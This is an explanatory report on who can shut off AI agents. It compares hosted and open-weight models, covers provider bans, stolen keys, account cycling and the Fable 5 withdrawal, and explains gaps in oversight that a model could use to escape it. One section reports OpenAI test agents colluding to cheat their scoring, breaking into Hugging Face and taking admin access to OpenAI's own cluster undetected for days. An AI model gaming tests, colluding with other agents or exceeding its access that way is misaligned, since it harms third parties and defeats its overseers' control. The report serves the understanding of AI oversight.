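# Open-Weight Models and AI Agents That No Provider Can Shut Off

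## What an agent needs in order to run, and who controls each part

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps. Many agents send each request over the internet to a company that runs the model, and they stop working if the company refuses to answer. Other agents use a model that its developer has published for anyone to download, and they can run on any suitable machine their operator chooses. This raises the question of who can turn off an agent that runs on its own copy of a model.

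Two small firms might each use an agent to watch a shared mailbox. Every half hour, the agent reads new mail, drafts answers to routine questions, and messages a staff member if something looks urgent. The first firm's agent calls Claude, a model that Anthropic runs and sells over the internet. The second firm's agent uses a small Llama model from Meta that the firm has downloaded onto an office computer.

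Both firms could use the same software for everything except the model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that spread quickly in early 2026, can schedule these half-hourly checks. The examples on OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation page set the model for the checks to `anthropic/claude-opus-4-6` and suggest `ollama/llama3.2:1b` as a cheaper choice. Switching between them means changing one line in a settings file. If Anthropic closes the first firm's account, its agent fails at the next check. Meta can't stop the second firm's agent this way because the firm has no account with Meta.

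### The parts of an agent

A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as parameters that represent the strength of the connections in a neural network. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has those files can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. A hosted model's weights stay on machines that the provider controls, and users can reach the model only through an API, a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another.

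A model's weights cannot run on their own. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the release also includes the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. Most developers of open-weight models do not release their training code and data, which is why Bengio and colleagues avoid calling these models open source. Running a model requires neither, so withholding them does not let a developer shut an agent off.

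Inference is the process of using a model's weights to produce an answer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software translates the prompt into a sequence of integers, called tokens, the model produces new tokens a few at a time, and software translates those back into text. A runtime is the software that loads the weights and carries out these steps. Common runtimes include Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM. An inference provider is a company that operates a runtime on its own machines and sells the output. It may or may not have developed the model.

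A model by itself answers a prompt and stops. It becomes an agent when it runs in a harness, a program that gives it tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight functions and illustrates them with an agent that researches questions on the web. That agent's harness plans the searches, keeps the notes, confines the agent to certain websites and one folder, asks for approval before the agent signs in anywhere, and ends the run at a time limit. The choice of harness can affect performance considerably. The paper cites a test of 50 programming tasks on which the same Claude model scored 12% in one harness and 2% in another.

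The harness is built around a loop. It sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes one piece of work. If the model is hosted, each pass through the loop is a new request to the provider's servers. The provider can refuse any of these requests, so it can halt the agent without access to the operator's machine.

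The operator keeps nearly everything else. In OpenClaw, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes it, the agent's persona, instructions and notes about its user are stored as text files in a workspace, and the harness inserts them into the prompt on every turn. An operator who loses access to a hosted model can therefore keep the agent by giving the same files to another model. Codex can also switch models, because it will send its requests to any server that supports the API it uses. *Responses*, a page in the manual for LM Studio, a program for running models at home, shows a local server that supports this API running gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The transfer is not perfect, because OpenAI encrypts some of its models' reasoning in a form that only its own servers can read.

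The harness and the runtime each need a machine. They can share one, but OpenClaw's *Common recipes* also cover running the model on a second computer in the same building or in the cloud. Whoever owns or rents out a machine is its compute host. An ordinary computer can easily run a harness, but the largest open-weight models are hard to serve, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) expects mainly well-resourced groups to be able to serve them.

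Agents also need a network connection, both to send requests to a model hosted elsewhere and to act on the outside world. An agent whose model runs on the same machine needs the connection only for its actions. If someone disconnects that machine from the network, the agent can keep running but can no longer affect anything beyond it.

Credentials are the keys, passwords and login tokens that give an agent access to other people's services. Nous Research's *LLM and Model Providers*, the setup guide for a harness called Hermes, lists about forty ways to connect a model. Nearly all the commercial ones require a key or an account, but a model server on the same machine may need neither. A local model removes only the need for this credential, so the second firm's agent still needs the password to the mailbox.

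The operator normally pays to run an agent. Providers usually charge by the token for hosted models and by the hour for rented machines, while an owned machine adds to the operator's electricity bill. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a class of agents that would earn enough to pay for their own inference and storage without a fixed human sponsor. Such agents would still depend on suppliers, who could refuse to serve them.

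### Four arrangements

These parts combine in four common ways. In the first two columns of the table, the harness runs on the operator's computer and the model runs elsewhere. In the other two, the harness and model run on the same machine. The operator can stop the agent in all four cases. Bold type marks any other party that can stop it by withholding the part it controls.

| Part | Hosted model | Open-weight model served by an inference company | Open-weight model on a rented machine | Open-weight model on an owned machine |
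|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | **Developer** holds them, sometimes with a partner | **Inference company** holds a copy | Operator holds a copy | Operator holds a copy |
| Inference | **Provider** | **Inference company** | Operator | Operator |
| Harness | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Machine | **Provider** for the model, operator for the harness | **Inference company** for the model, operator for the harness | **Compute host** | Operator |
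| Network | **Internet carrier** | **Internet carrier** | Host and carrier can isolate the agent but not halt its loop | Carrier can isolate the agent but not halt its loop |
| Credentials | **Provider** issues the model key; other services issue theirs | **Inference company** issues the model key; other services issue theirs | **Compute host** controls the account for the machine; other services issue theirs | Other services issue theirs; the model needs no key |
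| Money | **Provider** bills the operator | **Inference company** bills the operator | **Compute host** bills the operator | **Electricity supplier** bills the operator |
| Does a model provider have a switch? | Yes | Yes, the inference company; the developer has none unless it serves the model itself | No | No |

The important difference is between the second and third columns. An agent that calls an open-weight model through an inference company depends on a provider much as the first firm's agent does, even though the weights are public. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) draws the same boundary. Its method for tracing a misbehaving agent to the account behind it covers both proprietary models and open models that companies such as Fireworks AI serve, because in both cases a vendor receives the calls and can log them against an account. The method does not cover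 agents whose models run entirely on infrastructure the operator controls. According to the paper, most people who want a capable agent choose a vendor, as malicious operators do, because this spares them the engineering and gives them the strongest models.

An inference company can shut off an agent only on its own service, because another company can load the same weights. The inference company sees the text that goes into and comes out of the model, but it doesn't see the agent's tools or its actions in the world.

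Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do with a model that it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The developer loses all these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded. That loss does not settle the much larger question Toh and Jain then ask, which is whether anyone can control what happens downstream. The right-hand columns of the table still list, in bold, firms that sell computing or electricity, though these firms may not know that an AI model is involved.

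### What the claim means

The claim to test is that no model provider can shut off an agent that runs on downloaded weights, on a machine its operator owns or rents. The developer cannot recall the weights, and the harness does not go through an inference company to reach the model. The claim would be false if, for example, the weights needed a periodic signal from the developer to keep working.

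The operator can still stop the agent by closing the program, and a compute host can switch off a rented machine. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that trade and hire on blockchains, which are shared ledgers maintained by thousands of independent computers. They describe this infrastructure as built so that no one can shut such an agent down. But even their agent freezes when its wallet cannot pay for the next transaction, though anyone can restart it by adding funds.

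*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts AI agents with an escalator, where a red button stops that one machine and anyone present may press it. Many actors share control over an agent, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another. An instance is one running copy of a model or an agent. Any number of machines can load the same weights, and each then runs its own instance. If the second firm switches off its office computer, it ends one instance and doesn't affect anyone else's Llama. A provider that withdraws a hosted model, by contrast, can cut off every agent that calls it.

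### Why persistence matters

A chatbot runs only when someone writes to it, so it effectively stops when its user leaves. Codex works similarly in ordinary use, ending each turn with a message and returning control to the user. A persistent agent keeps running, or restarts itself, without a person starting each task. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) dates the mainstream adoption of persistent personal agents to early 2026 and describes their common design, which includes memory that lasts between sessions, access to tools, and a link to messaging services such as WhatsApp or Slack.

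An agent keeps acting without new messages mainly because a timer starts its turns. OpenClaw starts a turn every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day if the operator sets no quiet hours. On each turn, the harness prompts the model to consult a checklist, if there is one, and act on it. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed phrase, which the harness discards. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send the results of these turns to any outside channel, so the agent can work for a long time without its operator hearing from it. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar timer in Hermes, which wakes an idle session on a messaging platform without any new message.

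A chatbot does nothing more once people forget about it, but if the second firm forgets about its agent, the agent will keep reading mail until the computer breaks, the power fails or someone changes the mailbox password. The first firm's agent would also keep running, but Anthropic could notice it, and an unpaid bill would probably stop it.

This kind of neglect can leave an agent without an operator, the person or organisation that launches an agent and answers for it. Hu and Fangting write that a human usually funds the wallet, provides the computing, sets the objective and answers for the consequences. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an agent has no legal identity and that nothing records the person behind it. Agents can also create other agents, which the responsible person may not know about.

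An ownerless agent is a running agent that no identifiable person or organisation controls or answers for. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents whose owner has died and agents whose controller is hidden behind anonymous companies. Hu and Fangting add cases where the owner loses the keys or an organisation's members drift away. An ownerless agent isn't necessarily self-funded, since it may run on a server that somebody prepaid, and an agent that pays its own costs may have an owner who can switch it off. A provider may also still be able to shut off an ownerless agent. If the first firm dissolved and left its agent running, Anthropic could still cut it off. If the second firm did the same, the operator would drop out of the last column of the table, leaving only the electricity supplier and whoever found the computer able to halt the agent.

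## How hosted model providers cut off abusive agents

Anthropic can quickly stop the first firm's mailbox agent by closing one account. Working out which accounts to close takes much longer, because a provider serves many customers and most of their agents are doing nothing wrong.

### From a warning sign to a ban

On Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company divides its enforcement work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

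Detection relies heavily on classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for signs of prohibited use. A classifier can block a request immediately, and the model can also refuse it, but neither closes the account, so the agent can send another request. A block can also lead the provider to investigate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. The subject and a link to a military institute worried Anthropic's staff, who traced the request to a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists working in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

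Other cases begin with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its service led Anthropic to an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

Investigators then review what the account has done and look for the same user's other accounts. They can see material that outsiders can't, such as plans, drafts and unfinished code. Several Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but named their employers and job titles in their conversations with Claude.

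Attribution can mean linking activity to an account or identifying who is behind it, and a provider needs only the first to ban a user. Anthropic banned a user who was drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, although it couldn't say which organisation the user worked for. Identifying the organisation helps when one organisation controls thousands of accounts, because the provider can then ban them together.

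Closing an account also disables its API keys. A provider can instead revoke a single key and leave the account open, which makes more sense if someone has stolen the key from an honest customer.

After the ban, the provider updates its classifiers with what it learned and shares indicators with other companies and with governments. Indicators are traces such as domain names, network addresses and social media handles, which other companies can look for in their own records. Sharing them can let a partner act where the provider can't. In 2025, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that were developing malicious software, and the company hosting the code took it down.

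### What a revoked key does to a running agent

When the ban takes effect, the harness keeps running on the operator's machine, and so does any command it has already started. The next time the harness sends a request to the model, the provider's server returns an error instead of an answer or a tool request. The harness may retry a few times, but the work stops there, possibly halfway through a task. If a timer starts the agent's turns, as in OpenClaw, the harness will send another request at the next interval and receive the same error.

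An agent that has been cut off can't tidy up or hand over its work, because it needs the model to plan those steps. But its files survive, so an operator with another key can restart it.

Software that the agent has finished also keeps working after a ban if it doesn't call the provider. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform runs on the agency's premises with local models. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban interrupted the consultant's design work but did not affect the platform. Anthropic also banned a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

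### What the providers have reported

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Such a network can be a handful of accounts or a large criminal business.

Anthropic has published more detail about individual accounts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough evidence to classify the user's methods, so the total number of bans was higher. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so most of these bans cut off access to an agent as well as a chatbot.

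The researchers gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that rise, but they also saw more users asking for help with operating inside networks they had already entered.

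Their results suggest that counting suspicious requests is a poor way to find the most dangerous agents. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue and several low-risk users had used more. The campaign stood out because its operators had built a harness that let Claude carry out successive stages with little human help. A provider has to look at an agent's work as a whole to recognise this, since the individual requests may look much like other people's.

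Neither company's figures show what share of abusive agents it catches, because they leave out operations that nobody noticed. Anthropic's September report also covers only cases the company chose because they were notable or new.

### How long operations last before a ban

Anthropic reports how long individual cases lasted but not the average time from first misuse to ban. Criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen API key for about three weeks. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against political parties and media organisations using only stolen keys. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, though Anthropic's classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models.

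These delays are long compared with the speed of the attacks. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the intruders used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A ban on the second day would have been too late for the first company, although it could have protected the next target.

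Slower operations give the provider more time to act. Someone running a propaganda campaign may ask a model to plan it, invent fake authors and write the articles before anything appears in public. Anthropic was therefore able to stop several campaigns before they found an audience. It also banned a commercial surveillance vendor whose product was still in a pilot stage.

Some misuse is hard to detect. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy goods with military uses, and each request concerned something ordinary, such as a price quote, a supplier or a tender document. Anthropic describes this kind of work as particularly difficult to identify.

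### Coming back with new accounts

A banned user can open another account. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who switched accounts before any ban, using each for one conversation about one small improvement and then abandoning it. Closing any one of those accounts would have barely hindered the developer. OpenAI's systems for detecting cyber abuse still found the activity, and the company banned all the accounts it had linked to it.

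Google Cloud describes a larger-scale version, in which automated systems register accounts and cycle through them. The largest example in Anthropic's report concerns distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes the campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts were exchanging nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude, and Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The campaign was meant to collect training data and wasn't a case of an agent operating outside human control, but it shows that a well-funded customer can continue after thousands of its accounts are banned.

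The platform for life scientists also recovered quickly. Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the network that had disguised where its users were. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the platform's users still reached Claude through partner services that keep no record of what customers send. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts as it finds them.

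Providers respond by looking for behaviour that carries over from one account to the next. Anthropic banned a Bangladeshi operator who had used 29 accounts to generate fake news. It said it expected the people involved to return, and it built detectors for the way their operation worked. Anthropic can also require suspicious customers to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

The people running all these operations wanted to continue and could arrange new access. A forgotten agent would have no one to do that for it, so one ban would probably stop it unless it could get another account itself.

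### Stolen keys

When an agent uses a stolen key, the provider sees the account of the key's owner. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell the key, use it for free computing, and hide behind the owner's name. The method that Chocron, Gressel and colleagues developed for tracing an agent to a vendor account would therefore lead first to the owner.

When someone uses a stolen key, the provider has to tell the thief's requests from the owner's. The activist who ran on stolen keys for a month mixed their own traffic with that of the legitimate owners. Revoking a stolen key stops the thief from using it, but it also stops the owner's agents until the owner installs a new key. The thief may also have other keys. Some of the ShinyHunters intruders moved their work onto a victim's keys as soon as they had them, so banning the accounts they had opened themselves would have achieved little.

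Anthropic says that the thieves took these keys from its customers and never broke into its systems. Customers had often left the keys exposed in public code, websites or mobile apps. A provider can't fix this alone, because its ability to cut off abusive agents depends partly on how carefully thousands of other companies protect their keys.

Criminals also resell stolen access, and buyers can't be sure what they are getting. One group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but it connected customers to another company's model and stole their credentials. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of secretly sending almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as its own Kimi model's. If so, someone running an agent on that service would have thought Moonshot ran the model, but Anthropic could also have cut the agent off.

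### Moving to another model

A ban covers only the provider's own models. In the networks it banned in 2025, OpenAI increasingly found operators who were already using several models. The platform for life scientists switched models automatically, sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. An agent built this way may keep running without interruption when it loses one provider.

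Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Hermes, the harness from Nous Research, with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The hacker gave the agent instructions through a messaging app, and the agent then chose targets, looked for weaknesses and attempted break-ins without further help. All its attempts failed in the session the researchers recovered, from 7 May 2026. The hacker had more success working by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems. The researchers learned this because the agent had accidentally exposed the hacker's files to the internet.

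OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its models had refused requests that broke its rules. After further attempts, and before the researchers contacted the company, its safety systems flagged and disabled an account that OpenAI believes belonged to the campaign. There is much less evidence about Claude. The hacker's Claude Code history held ten entries, nearly all of them checks that the connection and the model worked, and none shows Claude refusing an attack. The researchers think that controls at the Western companies probably led the hacker to use DeepSeek. That is plausible, but the hacker had also set up four other Chinese models and may just have been comparing products.

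The hacker moved from OpenAI to DeepSeek, using DeepSeek's own API. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this agent didn't run on a downloaded copy, so DeepSeek could have cut it off just as OpenAI did.

Evidence of operators moving to their own hardware is less direct. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also described teams running DeepSeek and Qwen models locally. OpenAI couldn't confirm this and didn't establish which model, if any, had replaced ChatGPT in the Takaichi campaign.

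*AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), from the security company Check Point, reports that criminal forum users at all skill levels were exploring self-hosted models to avoid moderation and account bans and to keep their work private. Most were disappointed and complained that local models made things up. They discussed budgets of $5,000 to $50,000 and three to twelve months of training to get better results. One seller of hacking tools called local deployment "more of a burden than something productive". Many forum users therefore stayed with commercial models and exchanged advice on which providers were less strict.

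This is good evidence that bans make people want their own models, but weaker evidence of what those models can do. The forum posts date from early 2026, and some of the models users had installed came out in 2023. Check Point also notes that the most capable criminals leave few traces on open forums. By July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, could use an open-weight model running on its own machines to analyse a major break-in. The Malian platform shows that a state customer was also willing to rely on local models, at least for writing reports on the people it monitored.

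Hosted models still attract people who have alternatives. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that disguised their location to use ChatGPT even though OpenAI blocks access from the country and capable Chinese models were freely available. OpenAI couldn't determine why they chose ChatGPT. Providers can monitor and interrupt such users to some extent as long as they keep returning to hosted models. None of these reports documents an agent that lost its hosted model and then resumed the same work on downloaded weights, though a provider would have difficulty detecting this.

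### The Hugging Face intrusion

A provider can cut off an agent only once it knows that the agent is its own. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to discover that some agents were its own, even though they were running in its tests.

*'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, summarizes the investigations that followed. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks, about a third of which were impossible by mistake. From 7 July, some of the agents found a way to communicate and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 eventually took part. They reached the internet and, on 11 and 12 July, broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find information that would help them deceive the test's scoring system. Axios reports that roughly 700 joined the attack.

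Most of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July by closing the weakness they had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials. None of these steps required knowing where the agents came from.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public. The company had by then reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it didn't know which model the attackers had used, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with none. The log recorded what the agents had done on Hugging Face's machines, but not their exchanges with the model, which had taken place elsewhere. Hugging Face therefore didn't know which provider to call, or whether any provider could help.

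OpenAI held the missing records, but its alarm went off only on 19 July, triggered by a separate group of agents that had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. That discovery led staff to the attack on Hugging Face, eight days after it had begun. PYMNTS, a financial news site, reports that, according to OpenAI, each company's security team had found the activity on its own systems before the two made contact. OpenAI then confirmed in a blog post on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) was still working with outside advisers to check what the agents had done in its own network, at Hugging Face and to other third parties.

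There were earlier signs. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records that agents were already using an internal software service to communicate in May and caused an outage of that service in early July.

The usual enforcement steps didn't apply in this case because there was no customer, account or API key to investigate. But OpenAI held the weights, ran the machines and had started the agents itself, so it could have stopped them at any time if it had known what they were doing. A provider has much less control over an ordinary customer's agent.

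Other incidents took longer to trace. 80,000 Hours reports that in September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Because Anthropic's test runs had left records, it could search them after OpenAI's disclosure, and it found three cases among 141,006 runs in which its models had intruded on real companies.

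## Withdrawing a model and stopping its running instances

A provider that can't tell which agents are causing trouble can withdraw the whole model instead of banning individual accounts. Withdrawing a hosted model keeps new users out and stops the agents already running, since they depend on the provider at every step. If the developer of an open-weight model takes down the download page, some people who wanted the model won't get it, but every running instance continues as before.

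Withdrawing a model and stopping its instances are therefore separate acts, and they can combine in four ways:

| | Running instances stop | Running instances continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer withdraws the model** | Anthropic disables Fable 5 for all customers in June 2026 | Microsoft deletes its download page for WizardLM-2 in April 2024 |
| **Developer leaves the model available** | The second firm switches off its office computer while Llama stays online | A developer publishes a corrected version and leaves the old one up |

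A provider can stop some instances of a hosted model without withdrawing the model, by banning a single account. It can also close the model to new customers while letting existing ones keep using it. The developer of a downloaded model cannot choose whether existing users keep running it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was generally available, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model.

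According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the trouble began when Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report in which it had got around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still running when the deadline passed.

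The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It did not require Anthropic to switch the models off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

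Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the practical effect a "global kill switch". Several companies had to cut off access, though, because Anthropic also sells its models through other firms. Amazon's cloud service told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on the same day. All were established companies with a contract to protect, and none had a reason to refuse.

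The order's legal basis was weak, and the weakness is relevant to open-weight models. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein argues that export law would apply most clearly to a model's weights, since they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling their export would not have stopped those users from using the model, and the government needed an order about access.

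Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government might reply that access lets users copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay gives this argument little weight because the same rules exclude compiled software, even though a patient engineer can recover something like the source code from it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

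An order of this kind works only if someone controls access. If the Commerce Department sent the same letter to Meta about a Llama model that people had already downloaded, Meta could close its download page but could not do anything about the existing copies. The export rules also exempt widely disseminated software. The Harvard essay calls this exemption a plausible defence for Anthropic, and it seems to fit published weights better.

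The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had found only simple vulnerabilities that less capable models could also find. It later tested this and listed Kimi K2.7 among the models that succeeded. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, publishes the weights of many of its models. If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal took very little away from attackers, and a government that wanted to remove this ability from circulation would also have had to restrict models from other developers.

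### What happened to the agents

Claude Marketplaces, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's products, reported that new sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order didn't cover. API requests for Fable returned errors. An agent configured to use only Fable would therefore have stopped at its next step, as it would after an account ban.

Some agents had a substitute model ready. Cosmic, a company whose customers use agents to manage website content, redirected every agent that used Fable to Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026) claims that the agents had no downtime and that customers didn't have to do anything. The article is partly an advertisement and doesn't give the number of agents, but the claim is plausible because Cosmic only had to change which model the agents called.

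So the withdrawal ended every customer's use of Fable, but it did not stop every agent that had been using it. Withdrawing a dangerous agent's model may not stop the agent, because a weaker model may be good enough to continue the task. Anthropic would have had to refuse the agent every Claude model, and the agent could still have used a competitor's.

In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the consulting firm Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to older models. A substitute may do worse work, handle tools differently or have different safety behaviour, so Gartner recommended pausing any work that couldn't tolerate these changes. Some of that work might have to go back to people. Gartner thought the immediate damage was limited because Fable had been available for only three days. Withdrawing a model that businesses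 had used for a year would be a much harder test, and the June episode offers little evidence about how that would go.

The government approved Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day, though customers of the big cloud companies waited somewhat longer for Fable. Anthropic could restore access quickly because it had only stopped answering requests and had not destroyed anything.

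Fable came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Customers couldn't keep the old version. Restoring the model didn't automatically restore its instances at Cosmic, where agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless somebody changed the setting back.

The episode also affected models that weren't yet public. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that the order served as an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model more widely only after the government agreed. A government could put the same pressure on a company that was about to publish weights, but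 after publication the pressure could no longer change who could run the model.

### Attempts to recall published weights

Meta was the first large developer whose model weights leaked publicly. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent lets users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another.

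Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted the files or helped people fetch them, including one to GitHub about a script that downloaded the weights. The notices could get particular pages removed, but the BitTorrent copies had no central host to receive one. Within days of the leak, a programmer wrote the runtime llama.cpp to run the model on a laptop. Copies of the original weights were still on Hugging Face, under other users' names, more than a year later. In July 2023, Meta offered Llama 2 for download to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

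In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a set of language models, and took it down about a day later. The team said it had forgotten to complete toxicity testing, a check for abusive or harmful output that Microsoft required before release. People who had already downloaded the weights uploaded them again almost immediately, and inference companies sold access to the largest published version for a long time afterwards. The re-uploads were probably legal, because Microsoft had released the weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows anyone to redistribute them.

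Runway, a company that makes video and image tools, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and deleted its Hugging Face page in August 2024 without a public explanation. By then, the model was one of the most popular image generators in the world, and hobbyists had built thousands of variants on it. Another account soon uploaded a copy to Hugging Face. Programs set to load the model from Runway's old address failed until somebody updated them with the new one.

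In a narrower removal in 2025, Google took its Gemma models off AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a criminal allegation about her. Google left the weights available for download, and the removal did not affect people running Gemma on their own computers. Google could fully withdraw only the access it hosted itself, because it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

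None of the three attempts to remove weights recovered the copies, whether they had been public for a day or for two years. These are famous cases of popular models, however. If a developer quietly deleted a model that a dozen people had downloaded, perhaps nobody would upload it again or write about the deletion.

### What reaches a copy already on a disk

A runtime that loads weights from disk doesn't check whether the repository still offers the model. Deleting the repository page therefore has no effect on a running instance, and normally none on one that restarts.

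Software that downloads the weights each time it starts, as some programs on rented cloud machines do, is an exception. If the developer removes the model's page from the repository, the current instance keeps working, but the next one can't load. A developer can interrupt some agents this way, and it is probably the closest thing to a recall that a repository offers. An operator can avoid the interruption by saving a copy of the weights.

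Removing a model's original page also leaves modified versions of it online. Toh and Jain point out that many of the millions of models in public repositories are modified versions of a fairly small number of base models. People train these further, merge them with other models, or compress them to fit smaller machines, and then upload the results. Each new upload makes it harder to tell where a model came from, and a developer who wanted to remove everything derived from its weights would first have to find every version.

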